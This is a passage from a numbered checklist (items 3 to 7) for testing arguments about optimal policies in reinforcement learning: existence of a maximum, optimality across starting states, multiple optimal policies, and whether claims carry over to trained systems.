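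3. **If not, which theorem guarantees a maximum?** A finite V* or a solution to the Bellman equation isn't enough, as the stopping problem shows.
4. **Is the policy optimal from one starting state or from all of them?** Check which of these the later steps use.
5. **Does the argument use the policy's value, its behaviour or a formula for it?** If it uses only the value, try replacing it with V*. If it uses a formula, check that every term is finite.
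6. **Could there be several optimal policies?** A claim about behaviour should hold for all of them, or say which one it means.
7. **Does the conclusion concern a trained system?** Then the argument also needs evidence that training gets close to π*, and a proof that policies this close to optimal behave in the way it claims.
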